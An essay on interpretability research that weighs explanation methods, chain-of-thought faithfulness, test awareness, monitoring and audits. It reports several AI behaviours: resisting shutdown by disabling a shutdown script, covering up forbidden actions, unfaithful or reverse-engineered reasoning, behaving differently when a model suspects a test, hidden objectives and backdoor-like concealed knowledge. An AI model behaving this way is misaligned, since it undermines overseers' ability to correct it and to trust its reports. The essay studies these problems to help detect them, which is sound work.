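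Perhaps an engineer who only wants to predict and control a network doesn't need a unique explanation, as long as the rival explanations agree on every case the engineer will meet. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The counting and comparing explanations, however, agree on four inputs and disagree on the fifth. The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza is a current example of rival explanations for the same networks.

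*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation like any other statistical estimate. Researchers would declare which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. They would score it by its average error over those questions, compare that score with the scores for random networks, and state their uncertainty. If several explanations fit, they would report them all. For the two-neuron network, they would report "either A or B is enough, as far as we can tell" until someone tries the better test.

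*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that a published circuit depends on the researchers' choice of inputs, thresholds and procedure as well as on the model, but researchers seldom estimate how much the circuit would vary with those choices. A review by statisticians, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), found no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or likely to hold in new cases.

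### Quarrels over method

Interpretability researchers also disagree about which methods to trust. Some favour sparse autoencoders and related methods, while others favour interventions, in which they copy part of a network's activations from one run into another. Suppose a model is working out 2 × (3 + 5), and researchers think they know which activations store the sum in brackets. They replace those activations with the corresponding ones from a run on 3 × (2 + 1). If they are right, the answer changes from 16 to 6.

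In June 2026, Chris Potts of Stanford, who helped develop the second approach, published a rap, with his own annotations, in which the two sides insult each other. One charge against autoencoders is that the harder researchers push for a few tidy features, the less accurately those features reproduce the model. Another is that the method only appears to discover features without human guidance, because researchers tend to adjust the training until they get the features they expected. On a benchmark that Potts helped build, autoencoders did worse than simple baselines at steering a model's behaviour.

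He criticizes interventions almost as strongly. Researchers try them on every part of a network, and a flexible method applied in that many places will find something that fits, even in a random network. His preferred safeguard is to test explanations on new kinds of cases, because structure found in random networks tends not to carry over to them. He concedes this isn't a complete answer, because other researchers have proved that a powerful enough method can match arbitrary algorithms to a network.

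Researchers also disagree about whether the field should have standard tests at all. Chris Olah and his Anthropic colleague Adam Jermyn have argued that researchers still working out their goals need freedom to explore without benchmarks. Potts has some sympathy with this, but thinks that without shared tests a newcomer's idea has little chance against a famous laboratory's. He says that critical evaluations of autoencoders had little influence until prominent insiders expressed doubts, and that opinion then became far too negative. Potts's own methods were among the competitors, so he isn't neutral. Still, the random-network results suggest that the field needs tests that a favourite method can fail.

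### What models write about their own reasoning

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares such an answer with the model's internal computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimated that the sum was about 92. The other worked out that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

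When someone asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That is a correct way to add, but the model had used a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written but had to develop its own way of doing them, and nothing in that process would make its explanation match its method.

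Models answer some questions about themselves more accurately. In its 2026 work on the Jacobian lens, Anthropic found that when asked what it is thinking about, Claude names the concepts the lens picks up. Perhaps the two addition paths, like the running count of characters in a line, are in a form the lens can't detect.

A *chain of thought*, the working that a model writes before its answer, is more likely to be faithful than an account written afterwards. The model processes its working as it continues, so the working can affect the answer, though it doesn't always. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user had suggested that the result was 4. Claude couldn't calculate the cosine, so it worked backwards from the 4 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working changed to fit.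 On an easier problem, Claude could calculate the square root of 64 and got 8 whatever the user suggested.

Researchers have turned this kind of trick into a measurement. They put a hint in the prompt, pick out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

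Planted hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful reasoning without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one production model but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These rates don't conflict with the planted-hint results, because a model may seldom contradict itself and still leave out what influenced its answer. All these models are now more than a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

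*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) sums up the research since then, noting that a model's written working tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. On easier questions, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. Most tests also produce one result for a whole response, so this study compares how important each step looks to a reader with how much it affects the output.

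Other tests from 2026 differ over what the working should match:

- *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with what they write about themselves, compares the working with behaviour. If a model writes that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low, researchers raise the income and run it again. If the model still refuses, the stated reason wasn't the deciding one.
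- *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to check whether an answer given after written working relies on the same internal features as an answer given directly.
- *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) follows the words that the Jacobian lens picks up, layer by layer, while a model writes its working. It locates the difference between faithful and unfaithful working in how content moves through the layers, and not in any single layer.

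The loan test is the easiest to trust because it needs no theory of the model's internals, but a model can pass it and still depend on other factors that nobody thought to vary. The comparison with direct answers is harder to interpret. Written working that really helps should change how a model reaches its answer, so a difference in features between answers with and without it could be a good sign. Both internal tests also depend on tools whose faithfulness is uncertain.

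### Rudin's dilemma

Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who regards COMPAS as a black box because it is proprietary, doubts that it makes sense to explain black boxes used for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that always agrees with the black box could replace it. If the explanation sometimes disagrees, people can't rely on it, because they don't know whether it is right in a given case.

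Suppose a lender explains its neural network with a short rule that makes the same decision as the network for 90% of applicants. Out of 1,000 applicants, 100 would receive an explanation that doesn't match the network's decision. The explanation could also be wrong for the other 900, since the network may have reached the same decision for a different reason.

An explanation that could replace the network would often be welcome. For addition modulo 113, the formula is a better tool than the network. For a large language model, the only description known to match its behaviour every time is the model itself, which is too big for a person to grasp. Schuster and Boge describe the resulting trade-off, in which an explanation becomes easier to understand as it leaves out more detail. They cite the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who treats the choice as minimising a weighted sum of the explanation's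 size and its discrepancy from the model. The right weights depend on the purpose. An engineer looking for a fault needs more detail than a customer deciding whether to trust a prediction.

An explanation that sometimes disagrees with the network can also be useful, provided people know where it goes wrong. "The output is 1 when exactly one input is on" doesn't cover an input of 0.5, but anyone who knows that can still rely on it completely when every input is either on or off. An average error rate is much less helpful. For instance, readers can't tell from Goodfire's average score for its neuron descriptions which descriptions to distrust.

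Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for the loan applicant, who gets one explanation, can't check it and has to live with the decision. She concludes that lenders should use a model simple enough to follow in the first place. The researchers who wanted to know why Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian were in a better position. The descriptions of the model's activations were unreliable in detail, but the researchers could check the lead they got from them against the training data. If the lead had been wrong, they would have lost only the time they spent searching.

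## How far does explaining lag behind building?

There is no standard measure of how far explaining models lags behind building them. One could compare a model's release date with the date researchers first describe its internal workings, the sizes of the models being built with those being explained, or the people and money devoted to each activity. The evidence for all of these comparisons is limited.

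### Delay, size and resources

The delay depends mainly on what counts as an explanation. The Chinese company behind Kimi introduced its K3 model around mid-July 2026. By October, Cammarata had examined K3 and reported in an essay that its neurons were about as readable as those of much smaller models, a delay of about three months. In the same essay, he calls his improved InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. The original InceptionV1 dates from 2014, so by that stricter standard the delay is about twelve years, and his claim is about a retrained version.

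Developers can start earlier because they have the weights before anyone else. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, read descriptions of Claude Mythos Preview's activations while checking the model. A company may face almost no delay in answering a narrow question about its own model. But no published list pairs release dates with first detailed accounts, so there is no average delay to quote.

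Size is easier to compare, at least for models with downloadable weights. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while most of the recent work on neurons used far smaller models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced an improved version of the Jacobian lens, and the accompanying public demonstration also used far smaller models.

| Model studied | Parameters | How many times larger K3 is |
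|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Goodfire's measurements) | 35 billion | 80 |
| Qwen3-32B (Cammarata's audits) | 32 billion | 88 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (the lens demonstration) | 27 billion | 104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the "John" neuron) | 8 billion | 350 |

These ratios exaggerate the lag for people inside the companies. Anthropic's researchers have applied their tools to the company's commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of those models, so outsiders can't calculate a ratio for them.

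Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from 2025, put the number of full-time interpretability researchers in the world below 150. This is a guess, but it is the only headcount with a traceable source. A low number suited Goodfire's argument that the field was young and worth joining. There is no matching count of the people who build models.

Spending is no clearer as a measure of the gap. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The talks show that a leading developer thinks the research may be worth paying for. But there is no public figure for what the world spends on interpretability, so we can't compare it with spending on building.

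### The pace of building

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It tests models on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long people took to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

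Over t months, that rate multiplies the time horizon by

2^(t/3.6)

The horizon doubles 3.33 times in a year, so it grows about tenfold. In nine months it doubles 2.5 times, growing to 5.7 times its original length. Suppose a team begins a nine-month study of a model with a horizon of 27 hours. If the trend holds, the newest models will have a horizon of about 153 hours, or nearly four working weeks, by the time the team finishes. The developer may already have replaced the model the team studied.

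The trend has held up reasonably well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would leave annual growth between eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis also couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might affect the doubling time too. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

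Progress on messier work looks much less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with internal findings from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. So the nine-month team might not be quite as far behind as METR's trend suggests.

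A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't make a model ten times harder to explain. METR measures what models accomplish in units of human working time, which requires no knowledge of their weights. A model can even become easier to explain as it becomes more capable, as the network that adds modulo 113 did when it grokked.

But longer tasks give researchers more to read. An agent that completes a task that would take a person 27 hours may leave a record far too long for natural language autoencoders to cover. This makes it harder to find out why the agent ignored a particular instruction.

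Progress in explaining models has no doubling time to compare with METR's. Nobody has measured Hilton's 0.01% or Cammarata's 90% the same way from year to year.

### Amodei's forecasts

In April 2025, Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and made several statements that people can now check, at least in part:

- AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.
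- Anthropic's goal was that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.
- On its current path, interpretability would become an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He meant a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power, even in very advanced models. He said he would bet strongly on this.

It is too early to judge the MRI forecast, because its window opens in 2030. The 2027 goal is nearly due, and nothing Anthropic has published suggests it has been reached. Neither the company's natural language autoencoders nor its Jacobian lens is dependable enough yet.

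Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). Its main aim used to be to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but it now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It is therefore getting harder to detect problems by reading what a model writes, while the interpretability tools meant to replace that reading are still immature.

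Lindsey's team has also spent much of its time investigating incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Finding an incident's cause afterwards is useful, but the 2027 goal was to detect problems.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made a similar move a year earlier. In December 2025, its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems the team could solve directly, with experiments to measure progress. Two of the field's best-known teams have now made a complete explanation a lower priority, so they are less likely to produce a full account of a large model soon. The MRI forecast could still hold, since a hospital scan can find a tumour without explaining how the brain works.

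Even in 2027 it may be hard to agree on whether Anthropic has met its goal, because nobody has a complete list of any model's problems to check whether a tool finds most of them. Amodei described an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Researchers know how many faults they have planted, so they can calculate a detection rate, although planted faults may be easier to find than those that training produces by accident.

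### AI agents that study networks

If people are too slow at explaining machine learning models, AI agents might do it instead. Researchers have built several agents for this, and the main difficulty so far is checking the agents' work.

*Mechanist* (2026) describes a team of agents that takes a topic from a person, proposes hypotheses, runs experiments using a library of 32 interpretability methods, verifies the evidence and refines its ideas. A shared memory of past findings and open questions helps the agents avoid repeating work. In the four case studies, Claude Opus 4.7 powered the agents at every stage, so an agent checking another's work may well miss the same things. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes another system, which explains features and looks for new ones.

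In tests, such agents have often struggled to interpret results. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) had agents use sparse autoencoders to find features. It scores them on how well they rank candidate features, what activates the feature they choose, and what happens when they use it to steer the model. The agents could design comparisons that ruled out false candidates, but they frequently misread the measurements.

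One way to test interpretability agents is to give them a problem that experts have already solved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) did this with six published circuit analyses. The agents' explanations seemed to agree with the experts', but the agreement hid problems with the evaluation. An agent's output can vary a lot from run to run, and there is often no known right answer. If the experts missed something, an agent that finds it loses marks. The agent may also have read the published answer during training.

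Agents don't necessarily benefit from looking inside a model, either. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that some current tools, such as activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations), give interpretability agents no clear gains. The survey notes that an agent can also work only from a model's behaviour, which is roughly what a patient person could do without access to the weights. Transluce, the lab that traced the 9.11 mistake, is training specialised models to answer questions about how other models behave. These models could be very useful to an auditor without making the audited network any less opaque.

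The most convincing automated results so far are the neuron descriptions from Tigges and colleagues, because the researchers tested them on the network instead of relying on a human expert to judge whether they sounded right. But the test covers one neuron at a time, and nobody has an equally simple test for explanations of how a hundred thousand neurons produce a decision.

AI agents do well in neighbouring research where results can be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and tested them against public benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times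 larger. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help. The work didn't require anyone to explain why the original model deceived people. It shows that agents can make quick progress when they have a score to improve, but interpretability mostly lacks such scores.

Agents seem unlikely to design good tests themselves yet. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

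Automation also speeds up building. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these estimates properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

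In 2025 Amodei thought very powerful AI might be two years away and the MRI at least five. If AI doubled the speed of all research, those times would shrink to one year and at least two and a half, so the MRI would still come later. For both to arrive at the same time, automation would have to speed up explaining at least two and a half times as much as it speeds up building.

### Slowing down the builders

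The other way to narrow the gap is to build more slowly. In 2025, Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China. They could then use part of that lead to improve interpretability before they built the most powerful systems. He doubted that companies within those countries would slow down for safety, because he thought market pressure was nearly impossible to resist.

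Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Amodei had announced a delay in training his company's next model. According to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic put off pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei did not say that the company was waiting for interpretability to catch up.

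The same passage says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That is at most the low end of the lead he had hoped for, and a country that gave up six months of it might have no lead left.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would achieve little. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for, modelled it and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so researchers can keep improving their methods in December and use them in January. Three days is about 1% of the time a nine-month study takes.

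Waiting periods would have a larger effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the next one. The AI Futures Project expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If it continued this throughout the period of rapid progress, the same milestones would come about two and four weeks later, respectively.

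A waiting period is more useful for interpretability than a delay in pretraining, because the new model already exists and researchers can study it. Two weeks is enough to run existing tools on the model and follow up a few suspicious results. Ninety days might be enough to investigate one behaviour properly, if researchers already know which one to look at.

Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China, and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. If the MRI is at least three years away, the delays Amodei supports are all far shorter than the wait.

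### Do explanations expire?

Specific findings about one model mostly don't carry over to the next, which makes slow explanation a bigger problem. A new training run produces new weights, so a neuron that stood for Colorado in one model may do something else in its successor, and researchers have to label everything again. The relabeling is tedious but well suited to automation.

Interpretability methods last longer, because they can be moved from one model to another. Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens on Claude, and within months Ayonrinde and Lindsey had a version running on a Qwen model, built by another company. Their version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. It detected intermediate steps in models' reasoning more reliably than the original lens. The newer method replaced the older one because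 it worked better, not because the models had changed.

New designs can make networks harder to explain, but they don't always. Kimi K3 uses its makers' own form of attention, so researchers may have to rework any tool that assumes the standard kind, though Cammarata found the model's neurons no harder to read. The design improvements that made InceptionV1 easier to read were introduced to help deep networks learn, and the readability was accidental.

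Changes in training are a bigger worry now. A model that does more of its reasoning internally reveals less in its chain of thought, even if its architecture hasn't changed. An auditor who relied on reading that text could learn less from it with each release, and nothing in the text would show the decline.

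## Does the lag justify interpretability research, and of what kind?

The case for interpretability research depends on whether testing is good enough and, if it isn't, whether looking inside a network reveals things that testing misses. The lag between building and explaining doesn't by itself justify spending money to close it, because developers could test their models thoroughly without studying how they work inside.

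### What a clean test record leaves open

Behavioural testing means judging a model by its outputs on chosen inputs, and even a perfect result leaves room for failures. If a model fails on a share p of all inputs, its chance of passing n randomly chosen tests is

(1 − p)^n

This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is roughly the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n tests without a failure. After 10,000 such tests, the model could still fail on 3 inputs in 10,000. At that rate, if it handled 10 million requests a day, it would fail 3,000 times a day.

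The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what people will type. Testers can try only the prompts they think of, and millions of users, some of them hostile, will try others. Developers find jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) by trial and error and don't know how many remain. Amodei hopes that looking inside a model might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. He also gives a commercial reason for looking inside models. Companies keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because they can't set limits on its errors, and the law sometimes requires an explanation, as it does for mortgage decisions.

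A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to remove hazardous knowledge, then check the result by asking questions the model should no longer be able to answer. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been made to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models scored worse on the questions, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases with something like a backdoor, a concealed switch that changes how a model behaves. A developer who looked only at the scores could have released a model that still contained the hazardous knowledge.

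### Models that suspect a test

Testing gets harder still when the model can tell that it is in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government.)

Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but suspects it is being tested in 960 of them. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, passing all 1,000 puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on its failure rate. If suspicion makes it behave well, only the other 40 tests count, and the upper bound rises to about 7%.

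A model that thinks it might be in a test may still behave as it otherwise would, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks Claude to do so. But testers can't easily confirm this from outputs, because they would need many cases in which the model doesn't suspect a test for comparison, and they have too few.

Developers can also monitor models after release, usually by having another AI review an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

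Better tests would help, and researchers are working on them. Developers increasingly use automated auditors, language models that question a new model across many scenarios before release. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, note that these auditors largely fail against models trained to resist them. They tried to train a better auditor on models with planted faults. At first it learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including models with no planted fault. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then matched the much larger Opus 4.6 overall. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about level with Opus 4.6's 13.1, while its audit quality score reached 72.7. Realism seems to be the weak point, and it is what an auditor needs most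 when the model it is auditing is looking for signs of a test.

### Safe because they can't do much

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much a developer can currently establish about its own models. The company argues that it is "very unlikely" that a model's behaviour is pervasively and severely misaligned without its knowledge. It combines four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training it used, and its alignment tests. Each alone supports at most "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they are independent, but if models behave well only when they suspect a test, both the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic lists as a limitation that this kind of awareness may be more common than it believes.

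Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

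The best argument for looking inside models is that we will need a new reason to be confident they are safe. Models are quickly becoming more capable, so "it can't do much harm" becomes a worse reason with each release. Behavioural tests are a poor replacement because models are also getting better at recognising them. None of this shows that interpretability can provide a better reason, which has to be judged from its record.

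### What looking inside has added

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the planted-fault experiment that Amodei described, to find out whether auditors could discover a hidden objective. They trained a language model on documents claiming that reward models, the programs that score a language model's outputs during training, have quirks such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these quirks, and it went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model prompts and had no access to its weights or training data.

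One team's failure is weak evidence about the value of access. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind admired the exercise but pointed out that the data included the obviously suspicious documents. Some of the winning solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents, and a real audit may have none to find.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since answered part of this objection. They gave the same flawed model to AI agents, some equipped with natural language autoencoders. The agents with autoencoders found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data. But the fault was still a planted one, so it may have been unusually easy to find.

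Single neurons have had mixed results as detectors of harmful text. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected needed no extra training and generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a company that knows what it is looking for and has labelled examples should train a classifier.

Neurons are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Shone and Dunlap took models that had been given a hidden behaviour through further training and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, which helped an auditor find the behaviour. The planted faults included backdoors and "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The comparison needs a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, which developers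 normally have but outsiders often don't.

The best-known practical success concerns test awareness. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model and found that the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then found a pattern in the activations that represented being in a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The 0% result had apparently depended on the model recognising the tests, which no one could have measured by reading its answers.

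Another possible explanation is that the subtracted pattern also contained something to do with misbehaviour, so removing it caused the bad actions instead of revealing them. In that case, 0% would have been the right answer. Nanda's team raised this possibility but doesn't think it is what happened.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe what Opus 4.6 took its situation to be, so they checked internal readings of "this is a test" by changing the situation and seeing whether the readings changed too. Signs of test awareness appeared more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made an evaluation more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In one well-known test, a model learns that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair, and has the chance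 to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning that the scenario might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the words "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Such tools were most recently used before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the awareness to a definite choice the model had made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because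 the 43% figure doesn't show whether the model was hiding something, which would be alarming, or merely working out what the testers wanted to know, which would be harmless. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 at least produced a second number to compare with the first.

### Is the return too low?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability has had a fair chance and failed. In their 2025 AI Frontiers essay, where they dismissed a decade and a half of findings, they argue that companies and talented researchers have put years into the work and got very little out of it. They say this was predictable because a large model is too complicated to compress into an explanation that a person could hold in mind. They would rather study models from the top down, starting with patterns across the whole network, as meteorologists study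 weather systems without following molecules. Hendrycks had already left interpretability off his 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. He also helped develop the top-down approach that the essay recommends, so he has an interest in its success.

The dismissal goes too far. The formula for addition modulo 113 still predicts the network's answers, even though researchers dispute one of the steps, and the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations led researchers to the faulty training data behind its replies in Russian. But the evidence on the research's return supports Hendrycks and Hiscott more than interpretability researchers might like. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is probably the field's best practical result, and it was top-down. Lindsey's team found one pattern across many activations and subtracted it, without working out any of the steps by which the model recognised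 a test.

Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders supports the same conclusion. Its interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them and reported in 2025 that they did worse than simpler methods at the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar prompts better than a plain probe trained directly on the activations, but this was mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, and at Anthropic they did no better than the simple subtraction for suppressing Sonnet 4.5's test awareness.

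The DeepMind team also drew a lesson about its own methods. It had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, and accuracy improved. But nobody knew how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful, so the team couldn't tell whether the improvement mattered. It cut back the work because the results didn't justify the investment, though it still values autoencoders for discovering things that no one had thought to look for.

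Nanda's objection is narrower and more damaging to the argument for looking inside models. In 2025 he argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Every current tool misses part of what a model represents, and researchers can't show that the missing part is harmless. When a tool finds no sign of deception, they can't tell whether there is none or the tool missed it. Nanda thinks behavioural methods are no more reliable, and concludes that developers should use several imperfect methods together.

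How much a second method adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of serious faults, and so does an internal tool. If their failures are independent, the two together miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they miss the same faults, the two together still miss 20%. A model that detects signs of a test can change its answers, but it may have no reason or ability to change the activations that an internal tool reads. This gives some hope that the two methods fail in different cases, though nobody has measured how often they do. The chance of catching more faults is a good reason to fund interpretability research, but it falls well short of the certainty that people sometimes expect from it.

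### Solving problems or understanding everything

Nanda's team turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks in a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The post advises researchers to start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a smaller, measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to know within about two weeks whether an idea is working. Nanda began his talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with the case studies that had persuaded him.

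One of the team's own cases shows how far this can get from reverse engineering. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that moving on to the next one would cause it to shut down before it had finished them all. A script in its working environment controlled the shutdown, and sometimes the model disabled the script, even when the instructions had asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They hadn't needed to look at a single activation. (Some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, according to later work by Palisade, a research group, so the explanation may not carry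 over.)

Pragmatists consider a project successful if it makes a measurable difference to a task that is a good enough stand-in for the real problem. They also count understanding as success if it yields a prediction that could have turned out wrong. They accept that much of a network may never be explained.

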